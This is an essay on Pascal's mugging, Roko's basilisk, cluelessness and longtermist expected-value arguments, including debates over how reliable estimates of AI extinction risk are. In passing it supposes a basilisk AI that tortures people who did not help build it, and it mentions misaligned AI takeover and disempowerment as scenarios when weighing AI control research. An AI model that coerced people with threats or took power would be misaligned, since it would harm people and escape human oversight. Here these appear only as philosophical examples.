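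A person can refuse without knowing anything about the AI, but no policy of refusal can deter an AI that would punish her for not helping regardless of her policy. Against such an AI, the Pascalian argument applies again, and she has to consider how likely complying is to protect her.

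## Opposite scenarios and unknown consequences

Complying might protect a person from the AI that Roko described but expose her to a different one. Suppose a rival superintelligence wants to discourage people from giving in to blackmail, so it punishes everyone who helped to build Roko's AI. If the two AIs are equally likely and equally cruel, complying is as dangerous as refusing, so she might as well keep her money.

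Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point, known as the many-gods objection. Pascal considered only one God, but another god might reward the followers of a different faith. A third might reward only atheists, perhaps because he admires people who won't believe without evidence. If each of these gods offers an infinite reward and has some positive probability, worship and atheism both have infinite expected value, even if the probabilities differ. A defender of the wager can reply that if two heavens are equally good, one should choose the likelier. But then she has to argue about which religion is more probable, and much of the wager's appeal was that it seemed to avoid that argument.

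### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, adapt this objection to finite rewards. They continue Bostrom's dialogue, and Pascal begins by letting his probability fall as the mugger's promise grows. He puts the chance that the mugger can deliver x happy days at

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss and says that, if he was going to offer x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently offering the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would offer x days with probability 1/2ˣ, so the number of colleagues exactly makes up for the improbability of a large offer. Each large offer now adds almost a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite. It stays infinite even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion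 that the mugger is serious about his colleagues. He could make his probabilities fall faster, but his only reason would be that he wants to keep his wallet.

A stranger then steps out of the shadows with a different argument:

1. To decide whether to pay, Pascal has to consider what might happen if he refuses as well as what might happen if he pays.
2. Refusing could also bring enormous rewards. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he turned the mugger down.
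3. For each fantastic reward he might get by paying, there is one of the same size that he might get by refusing, and he has no reason to think it less likely.
4. The mugger's promise doesn't upset this balance, because it is not evidence that he will deliver.
5. The two sets of rewards therefore cancel out. What remains is the wallet, and Pascal should keep it.

On this view, the mugger's trick is to mention the rewards on only one side of the choice.

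Hiller and Hasan think a person may discount a possibility that someone has just brought to her attention only if she had overlooked another of equal probability and value on the other side. If there is a series of such possibilities, she must be able to match them one to one with possibilities on the other side. For example, Pascal's wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home. It is equally likely to fly into Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it, so Pascal can ignore both possibilities. Hiller and Hasan do not think people should ignore small probabilities in general.

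But the mugger might also knock Pascal out. If we divide this danger into quadrillionths of a second, each moment's risk is tiny, but stepping back lowers every one of them. These risks count because no equally likely opposites cancel them. The tiny harm that one car journey does to the climate also counts, because it is more likely than an equal benefit. The argument therefore avoids the threshold rule's problem with risks that people can divide into many parts. But it defeats Balfour's mugger, who appeals to the tiny effects of everyday acts on future people, only where those effects have equally likely opposites. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of them do.

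The premise about the mugger's promise is the hardest to accept. Hiller and Hasan argue that someone with such powers would be unlikely to demand a wallet, so the demand is evidence that the mugger is a fraud. Suppose a being with those powers would demand a wallet one time in a million, and a fraud would do so one time in ten. Hearing the demand then divides the odds that he has the powers by 100,000. But this doesn't settle what he would do if he had them. Among beings powerful enough to keep such a promise and odd enough to demand a wallet, more may keep their promises than secretly reward refusal. If 51 per cent keep their promises and 49 per cent reward refusal, the two possibilities no longer cancel out.

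### How exact the match has to be

Such a small imbalance would usually be harmless. Here it is not. Suppose paying brings 10⁴⁰ happy days with a probability of 1.01 × 10⁻²⁰, and refusing brings the same reward with a probability of 1.00 × 10⁻²⁰. The net gain from paying is

(1.01 × 10⁻²⁰ − 1.00 × 10⁻²⁰) × 10⁴⁰ = 10⁻²² × 10⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸

About 99 per cent of the expected value cancels, but a billion billion days remain. The two probabilities would have to match to about 20 significant figures to bring the remainder below one day, or to about 40 if the reward were 10⁶⁰ days. The rewards have to match just as closely, because making one 1 per cent larger has the same effect as making it 1 per cent more likely.

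Opposite possibilities therefore solve the problem of unbounded value only if they cancel exactly, as Yudkowsky saw when he first described the mugging. No measurement could establish that they do, or that paying has the higher probability. If the true figures were reversed, refusing would come out ahead by 10¹⁸ days in the same calculation, so the mugger needs a reason to think that the imbalance is in his favour.

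The basilisk's defenders can point to an asymmetry in motive, since Roko gave his AI one and an AI that punishes people at random has none. The rival that punishes people for giving in to blackmail also has a motive, but like Roko's AI, it faces Yudkowsky's objection that punishing people for past choices gains it nothing. Another asymmetry is that someone who helps to build Roko's AI makes it slightly more likely that the AI that takes power is the one she helped. Even a shift of one part in a billion in the odds between the two AIs is far too large for their probabilities to match to 20 figures.

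At probabilities like Roko's, a rival scenario that is only roughly as likely as the basilisk makes some difference, but not much. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the basilisk tortures someone if she refuses, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival tortures her if she complies. Complying then reduces her risk by 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500. It is worthwhile only if the torture is at least 1,000 times as bad as losing her disposable income, rather than 500 times without the rival.

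### When ignorance justifies equal probabilities

If evidence can't establish an exact match, the case for one has to rest on the lack of evidence. The principle of indifference says that a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal probabilities. This seems right for a coin she knows nothing about except that it has two sides. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) illustrates the problem with applying the principle everywhere. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if they are "red", "blue", "green" and so on, depending on how many colours one distinguishes.

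Many philosophers conclude that the principle is false. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because people who interpret medical trials rely on something like the principle when they start from a flat prior. She thinks some restricted version must be correct, though nobody has yet worked out the restrictions.

She uses it to answer an objection by the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that we are clueless about the consequences of what we do. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and they then delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will probably change which child it is. That child's life, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

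These effects will not actually cancel out. If there are a million of them, each independent and equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 800 units from zero, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

However, the effects cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for any story about how this could happen, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking past leads to the dictator's birth. Greaves calls such cases simple cases of cluelessness and thinks they don't prevent us from choosing by expected value. She adds that an extremely unlikely effect still counts if the act changes its probability in a definite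 direction.

Greaves does not discuss muggers or basilisks, but her distinction can be applied to them by checking whether their opposites are exact counterparts. The flying wallet's opposite clearly is. The mugger's is less exact, because he tells the truth in one story and lies in the other. The basilisk's exact counterpart would be an AI that wants to arrive sooner and punishes people for bringing it about sooner, which makes little sense. The believable opposite is a different AI with different aims, so anyone comparing the two has to weigh reasons, and ignorance alone doesn't make them equally likely. As with the book covers, the probabilities also depend on how the possibilities are divided. If someone distinguishes only AIs that punish helpers from AIs that punish everyone else, each kind gets one half. If they count one possible motive for the first kind and three for the second,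 the figures are one quarter and three quarters.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves argues that cluelessness is a more serious problem when a person has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects tend to be much better, other reasons to think that the alternative's do, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this the complex problem of cluelessness.

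Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The standard estimate of its value counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and the total effect on other people may be larger than the benefit to the children. Emily Clough has raised a different worry, that health services funded by outsiders may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

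The evidence on how saving children's lives affects population is hard to combine. Mogensen (2019) reports in *Maximal cluelessness* that many studies find parents have fewer children when fewer of their children die, but some find that the drop in births is smaller than the number of lives saved. A larger population may put more strain on the environment but also produce more inventions, and either effect might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, a donation of about $4,500 that saves one child does more harm than good in expectation if it raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶.

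The principle of indifference does not help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people do not mirror the arguments that it has too few. Greaves points out that no sensible principle makes two claims equally likely whenever the arguments about them are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her contrast with the old lady, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The distinction does look blurred in places, since helping strangers might also encourage other people to be kind, and that effect is systematic rather than random.

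### Options that nobody can rank

Someone in this position may not have a definite probability. Mogensen describes an urn, devised by Daniel Ellsberg, that contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference is consistent only with a probability of black below one third, and the second only with a probability above one third. These people seem to treat the probability of black as somewhere between 0 and two thirds, without settling on a figure.

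Philosophers represent such a state of mind by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. Under decision theory's maximality rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set. If the functions disagree, she may choose either.

The donor cannot tell whether her long shot's chance of success is nearer to 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁹. Treating the sure rescue as worth exactly one life, the rule has these results:

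| Lives at stake | Change in the probability of saving them | Expected lives saved | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | +10⁻¹⁹ to +10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1,000 | neither |
| 10³⁰ | +10⁻¹⁹ to +10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ | the long shot |
| 10³⁰ | −10⁻¹⁹ to +10⁻¹⁵ | −10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ | neither |

If a decision-maker is unsure only about the size of a project's effect, raising the stakes can overcome her doubts. If she is also unsure whether the project would help or do harm, raising the stakes widens the range in both directions. An imprecise probability can therefore keep unbounded value from determining her decision, even without the exact match that Hiller and Hasan need, but only if the range includes a harmful effect.

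The conclusion is also weaker than theirs. If two enormous possibilities cancel exactly, Pascal should keep his wallet, because its loss is the only remaining consideration. But if he cannot rank paying and refusing, that loss doesn't settle the choice. Suppose that being tortured is a million times as bad as losing one's disposable income, and that complying with the basilisk costs that income and might reduce the chance of torture by as much as 1 in 500 or increase it by as much as 1 in 1,000. Counting the lost income as 1 unit, the value of complying could be anywhere from −1,001 to 1,999. A person therefore has no duty to comply, but the rule doesn't tell her to refuse either. A small change in the cost of complying would not alter this, whereas it would settle a choice between two equally good options.

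The rule has an awkward consequence, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if her probability for the claim ranges from below 40 per cent to above 60 per cent, the rule allows her to decline each bet in turn and end up with nothing. A stricter rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, avoids this but requires everyone to be extremely pessimistic. Orthodox Bayesians would say that she should settle on a single probability, and Greaves allows that they may be right.

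Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule. He also cannot prove that a rational person's range must be wide enough to leave the options unranked. He relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is too poor to justify a narrower range. For the same reason, he doubts that the rule would require anyone to fund projects aimed at the far future.

### Possibilities that have not occurred to anyone

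The discussion so far has assumed that the person knows which possibilities she is weighing, but DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that she usually doesn't. Many of the consequences that would matter most have never occurred to her, and she can describe others only vaguely. His argument is about impartial altruists, who care about everyone affected, however distant in space or time.

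A vague description such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers very different futures. The AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1 per cent of the territory. DiGiovanni imagines one probability function that gives these futures weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another that reverses them. If the first future has a value of 0 and the second a value of 1, the expected value of a takeover is 0.2 under the first function and 0.8 under the second. Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't remove the problem, because people can consider only a few distinctions at a time and each resulting category is still vague.

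The possibilities that nobody has described form a "catch-all". DiGiovanni argues that having no idea which option the catch-all favours doesn't justify applying indifference to it, because the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample. People who like to act may notice reasons to act, cautious people may notice dangers, and everyone is influenced by what their friends find interesting. Discovering a new danger should also change a person's view of what else she may have missed, but it is unclear by how much. We can't assume that these biases balance just because we don't know their overall direction.

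DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from disempowering humans. It might achieve this, but it might also make AI companies complacent. Even success might not be an improvement, depending on the values of the people who would be in charge instead. He assumes the research could change the probability that an AI disempowers humans and permanently imposes its values by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. He admits he invented these figures, and says nobody has grounds for more precise ones. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. He quotes them as saying that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

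This dispute was still open in 2026, when Tremlett and Aldred offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique (*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, 2026). One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that DiGiovanni's standard is what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and argues that people can reach that conclusion indirectly. Patients do something similar when they can't assess a treatment themselves but have good reason to believe that a competent doctor would recommend it. However, nobody has a track record for the far future like the ones doctors have for treatments.

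The basilisk is a possibility that people once overlooked. Someone deciding in 2005 whether to support AI research would hardly have considered it. If she would have been wrong to assume that she had listed every agent that might reward or punish her, someone who now knows of one more has little more reason to assume this.

### The sure rescue is not so sure

The obvious reply is that this objection also applies to the sure rescue. The comparison with the long shot valued that rescue at exactly one life, but saving a child has unknown consequences too. The priest Max Tremmel reported that his predecessor as choirmaster at Passau cathedral had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

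Mogensen accepts the implication. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a memorable experience. By the maximality rule, someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. A donor who rejects the long shot because of cluelessness therefore can't recommend the rescue on the grounds that it does more good overall. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he knows of no convincing decision theory that supports them while taking the uncertainty seriously.

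The problem extends well beyond charity. Greaves observes that governments face it when they consider going to war, and individuals when they choose a job, decide whether to have children or think about giving up caffeine. In each case there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and act, and she suggests that someone who froze every time would have something close to an illness. Donors who feel paralysed may be making the same mistake, though she also thinks their discomfort may have some other source.

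A person who is certain that saving the child is better than doing nothing can explain why in two ways. She can say that her judgement about the overall consequences is good enough, but an advocate of the long shot may then claim the same. Or she can say that she saves the child because the child is in danger and she can help, not because of the total value of the future. This second answer is consistent with DiGiovanni's argument, which concerns only what is best from an impartial point of view, but it is not available to anyone who thinks that only total consequences matter.

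The reply is also weaker when someone fears the basilisk for her own sake. She wants to avoid being tortured, and most of what affects her own welfare is familiar. She knows that a seat belt makes her safer, and any story in which wearing one provokes a future AI can be matched by one in which not wearing it does. She can therefore keep wearing it while admitting that she has no idea whether complying with the basilisk would make her safer or less safe.

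## When the far future may guide present choices

The most serious arguments for acting on the far future begin with dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and powerful AI systems that nobody can control, not with threats or strangers with magical powers. Any of these dangers could kill billions of people, and one that killed everybody would also prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who refuses Pascal's mugger may still have to accept an argument like this, depending on how small its probabilities are and where they come from.

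### What $100 can do

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions include which causes to fund and which career to choose. The far future here begins about 100 years from now. The paper developed from a 2019 draft and is now the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The figures below are from the 2021 version.

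Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To compare this with protecting the far future, they need to estimate how many people will live in it. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the solar system would allow about 10²⁷. Someone who gives that only one chance in a billion, and rules out anything larger, should still expect 10¹⁸. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also use 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ so that their case doesn't depend entirely on tiny chances of enormous populations.

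They expect some effects to last because extinction is permanent, while a humanity that avoids it may survive for a very long time. Multiplying the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the number of future lives gives the following results, in lives saved or made possible:

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
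| NASA's completed asteroid survey | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The AI row depends on two guesses. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century at 0.1 per cent, well below the 1 to 10 per cent that experts had tended to give. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk. Together, these guesses imply that $1 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and $100 would lower it by 10⁻¹².

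Of the options still open, only AI safety beats bed nets on the smallest estimate of the number of future lives, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI figures. Asteroid detection has much better data, but would need almost 10¹⁷ future lives to match bed nets. A sceptic can therefore doubt that money spent on AI safety has the estimated effect, and that the future is large enough for asteroid detection to match bed nets.

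Further research might find better ways to influence the far future. A government could fund that research, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a critic would also have to rule out these possibilities to show that the far future is beyond our influence.

### One donor's share

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses the example of a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000. If a donation's effect is proportional to its size, giving the money to AI safety has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. On the paper's smallest estimate of how many people will live in the future, that chance saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if she gives the money to bed nets.

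Acting on a one-in-ten-billion chance can seem fanatical, like accepting the mugger's offer in Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities are much larger for society as a whole. The $1 billion programme has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting disaster, which is higher than the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and people sensibly wear seat belts against that risk. Greaves and MacAskill concede that Shivani's own chance is smaller than those people normally act on.

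But a probability can be tiny for different reasons. Bostrom's mugger has a tiny chance of keeping his promise because his story is absurd, whereas Shivani's chance of making a difference is tiny mainly because she is funding a hundred-thousandth of a large project. If 100,000 donors each gave $10,000, they could fund the whole programme. A voter in a national election also has a tiny chance of changing the result, and few people would call that a case of Pascal's mugging. This defence works only if the whole project has a reasonable chance of success.

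The argument also requires that a benefit matter equally whenever it happens. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life now, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. The argument depends less on whether the absence of happy future people is a loss. Someone who denies that it is may see little value in preventing extinction for the sake of later generations, but an AI that took over might govern a vast population badly, and improving those lives would still matter.

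A person may not always be obliged to choose the best option, so Greaves and MacAskill add a moral premise. When the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the choice violates no serious moral prohibition, a person ought to choose an option close to the best. They say this doesn't justify atrocities, because prohibitions on serious wrongs are much harder to override and there is almost always a harmless way to achieve a similar benefit.

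### The 10⁵² calculation

An earlier and more extreme calculation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom estimated that a technologically mature civilization could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, assuming that computers can run human minds. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and then considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected benefit is

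10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's published answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* asks how he got this figure, which seems to be a mistake. The correct figure is ten billion times larger, so the mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, but it shows how little the conclusion depends on the details. On these assumptions, any act that reduces the risk by more than 10⁻⁵⁰ is worth more than one life, though no one could ever tell whether an act had reduced the risk by that much or increased it.

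The objections to Pascal's mugging apply fully here. They apply much less to spending on AI safety if we assume 10¹⁴ future lives. Bed nets would then be the better choice only if the spending reduced risk by less than 1/4,000 as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

### How long a difference lasts

Multiplying a reduction in risk by all future lives assumes that the effect of an act will last. Suppose instead that an act makes the world better by v each year, but each year there is a probability r that something undoes the difference. A war might destroy an institution that the act created, or a later disaster might kill a civilization that survived an earlier one. The chance that the difference survives falls each year, and the expected total is

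v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

If the act has a 1 per cent chance of being undone each year (r = 0.01), it is worth 100 years of benefit, even if civilization lasts for a billion years. If r is 10⁻⁶, it is worth a million years of benefit. A discount rate enters the formula in much the same way, so a 1 per cent discount rate would limit the value of the future about as severely as a 1 per cent r.

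Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses this idea to compare reducing the risk of extinction with spending the same money on people alive now. In his steady-state model, civilization stays at roughly its present size. In his cubic growth model, humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed, so the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. If the yearly benefit at time t is kt³ and growth never stops, the expected total is 6k/r⁴. Dividing r by ten then multiplies the total by 10,000, compared with only ten in the steady-state model.

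Under Tarsney's other assumptions, reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value in the steady-state model only if r is below about one in 100 million a year. In the cubic growth model, the threshold is about one in 10,000 a year. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, he deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, including a constant r, slow interstellar travel and cautious figures for how many people might live and how well. A civilization spread over many stars might become harder to destroy, so r might fall over time.

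Nobody knows r to within a factor of 1,000, and averaging over this uncertainty has a large effect on the expected benefit. Suppose a person is 99.9 per cent confident that r is 0.01, but thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it is 0.0001. In the steady-state model, the unlikely value accounts for about 9 per cent of the expected benefit. In the cubic growth model, it accounts for 99.999 per cent, so her decision rests almost entirely on the remote possibility that a difference will last more than a few centuries.

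Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if one maximizes expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. But on some reasonable views about the world, its advantage depends heavily on those probabilities. The disagreement over longtermism is therefore partly about decision theory and partly about facts, such as whether humanity will settle other stars. Someone who thinks space settlement is fairly likely and its results will last can accept longtermism without relying on minuscule probabilities.

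### Thorstad's corrections

A later disaster can also make it less valuable to prevent an earlier one. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three mistakes have led longtermists to overestimate the value of reducing existential risk.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that people could live on Earth for another billion years. That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds. A billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, the average risk per century would have to be no more than about 1 in 540,000. Making one century slightly safer wouldn't bring the average that low.

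Another mistake is to ignore the risks that remain after one has dealt with the first. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every later century, not far from Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century in *The Precipice* (2020). A humanity that survives this century can then expect five centuries in all, counting this one:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5

The value of making AI safer depends heavily on this later risk. If ten billion people live in each century and $100 still reduces this century's risk by 10⁻¹², the results are:

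| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.02 |

The first row matches Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. If the later risk is one in five, AI safety is only twice as good as bed nets, and if it is one in two, AI safety is slightly worse. Danger that never passes weakens the case for working on extinction risk because it makes the future being protected short, though people who think the world is extremely dangerous often see that danger as a reason to do the work.

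The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space and resources are available, as large estimates often do. Greaves and MacAskill mention in a note that richer societies tend to have fewer children, and that some writers expect the world's population to shrink for a long time after 2100. If the population halved every century from ten billion, the total number of future lives would be only about 20 billion, however long humanity lasted. That would reduce the AI figure to 0.02 lives per $100.

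A longtermist can reply that the danger may be temporary, because humanity may learn to control its most dangerous technologies or spread so widely that no single disaster can reach everybody. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and that otherwise it will stay at one in five. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 1,000 more, and the AI figure rises to about 10 lives per $100. Nearly all of this comes from the case in which the risk falls, but a 10 per cent chance is too likely to count as Pascalian. The dispute is then about whether 10 per cent is too high, and Thorstad has argued elsewhere that there is little reason to expect such a fall in risk.

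One commenter, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, complains that these are not mistakes in moral mathematics. They are assumptions about risk and population, and Thorstad leaves the moral calculation unchanged. The complaint about the title is fair, and it shows that Thorstad objects to the estimates rather than to the decision rule. His corrections should therefore persuade even a committed maximizer of expected value, if the facts support them.

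### Masrani against the numbers

Vaden Masrani goes further in *against longtermism*, arguing that such calculations should not guide decisions. He is responding to the 2019 draft, which assumes a future of 10¹⁵ people. On that assumption, giving Shivani's $10,000 to AI safety does as much good as saving 100,000 lives, while bed nets save one life per $3,500. Masrani objects to putting these figures on the same scale. Charities can count deaths and compare villages with and without nets, but the AI figure comes from multiplying assumptions, and no observation could correct it.

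The paper's revision history supports him to some extent. Both versions assume that $1 billion reduces the risk from AI by 0.001 per cent. But the main estimate of the number of future lives grew from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁴, so the estimated benefit of spending $10,000 rose a billionfold, from 100,000 lives to 10¹⁴. An estimate based on trials of bed nets could not change that much between drafts.

Masrani also argues that expected values over all possible futures are meaningless, because there are infinitely many of them and no principled way to assign them probabilities. He adds, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, since anyone who could predict a future discovery would already have made it.

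These objections seem to rule out too much. Bed nets also affect the far future, so if expected values over possible futures are meaningless, a donor can't use expected values to show that buying nets does more good overall than wasting the money. Masrani can reply that the donor should judge nets only by their measurable effects. That policy is reasonable for comparing health charities, but people who followed it in 1950 would have ignored the risk of nuclear war, because there was no record of a nuclear war destroying a civilization.

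The objection that no one can predict future knowledge is also weak against forecasts that don't depend on that knowledge. For example, we don't need to predict scientific progress to be confident that if everyone dies in 2100, no one will be alive in 2300. Astronomers can forecast where an asteroid will be without forecasting human discoveries. The objection is much stronger against forecasts of AI, because the danger and the remedy both depend on technology that people haven't invented yet.

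Masrani was especially troubled by a remark in the 2019 draft that people could often ignore, at first, the effects of an act over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. He feared that this would excuse people from caring about present suffering. The 2021 version still says that, where its thesis holds, people can identify the near-best options by initially considering only far-future effects. It adds that near-term benefits need not be small in absolute terms. Even so, someone who believes that far-future benefits are a trillion times larger might neglect them.

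Some positions fall in between. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* rejects both Masrani's view and the idea that effective altruists should work only on the long term, and says that large sacrifices now would need very strong reasons to think they will work. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks, a few kinds of decision and the value of spending a little more than we do today. So it could be right about the next $1 billion for pandemic prevention without bearing on who should be the next mayor or whether to spend half the world's income on the far future.

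### Are AI risk estimates good enough to use?

AI is the hardest test of these arguments because it has the strongest case for action in Greaves and MacAskill's table but the weakest evidence for its figures. In "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy" (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss arguments as Pascalian merely because the stakes are huge. He said Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and there is no good reason to favour one god over another. If there really were a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, its size would be a reason to worry, not to distrust the argument.

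The point is sound, but it assumes that someone knows the probability isn't tiny. In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody does. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of past impacts. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory, so estimates of its probability rest on subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these estimates as guesswork that looks more precise than it is.

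A good record of predicting elections, wars and prices may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The usual scoring methods also do little to expose exaggeration about rare events. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, someone who says 1 per cent when the true chance is 0.01 per cent loses only about 0.0001 points on average. It would take many similar questions to show that her estimate was 100 times too high.

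Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants exchanged arguments for months and were paid to persuade each other, but the gap remained. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent on the main question and 10 per cent on another.

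Grace's earlier survey of 352 researchers, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, also had a median of 5 per cent, so estimates changed little over several years of rapid progress. Researchers may have already expected that progress, or people may simply choose 5 per cent when they mean "unlikely, but serious". In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. That is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI will develop, but it does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is too low.

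Defenders of these probabilities reply that people have to make decisions anyway. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable has in effect treated the risk as small, and unreliability alone is no more reason to choose a low figure than a high one. In "In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities" (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a number is often a clearer way to express a judgement than a word like "unlikely". The number can be useful even if the person would readily change it on learning more. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this. They advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, instead of settling on one estimate and calculating the best response to it.

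How wide a range is tolerable depends on the policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people alive today, and count nobody else. If $1 billion averts 1 per cent of the risk, the cost per life saved is:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | about $3,300 |
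| 3% | 2.4 million | about $420 |

At the superforecasters' estimate, the spending is slightly more cost-effective than bed nets, even without counting future generations. Even at 0.1 per cent, it costs far less per life saved than the roughly $10 million or more that American regulators commonly assign to preventing a death. This is an ordinary safety argument, with probabilities far higher than those in Pascal's mugging.

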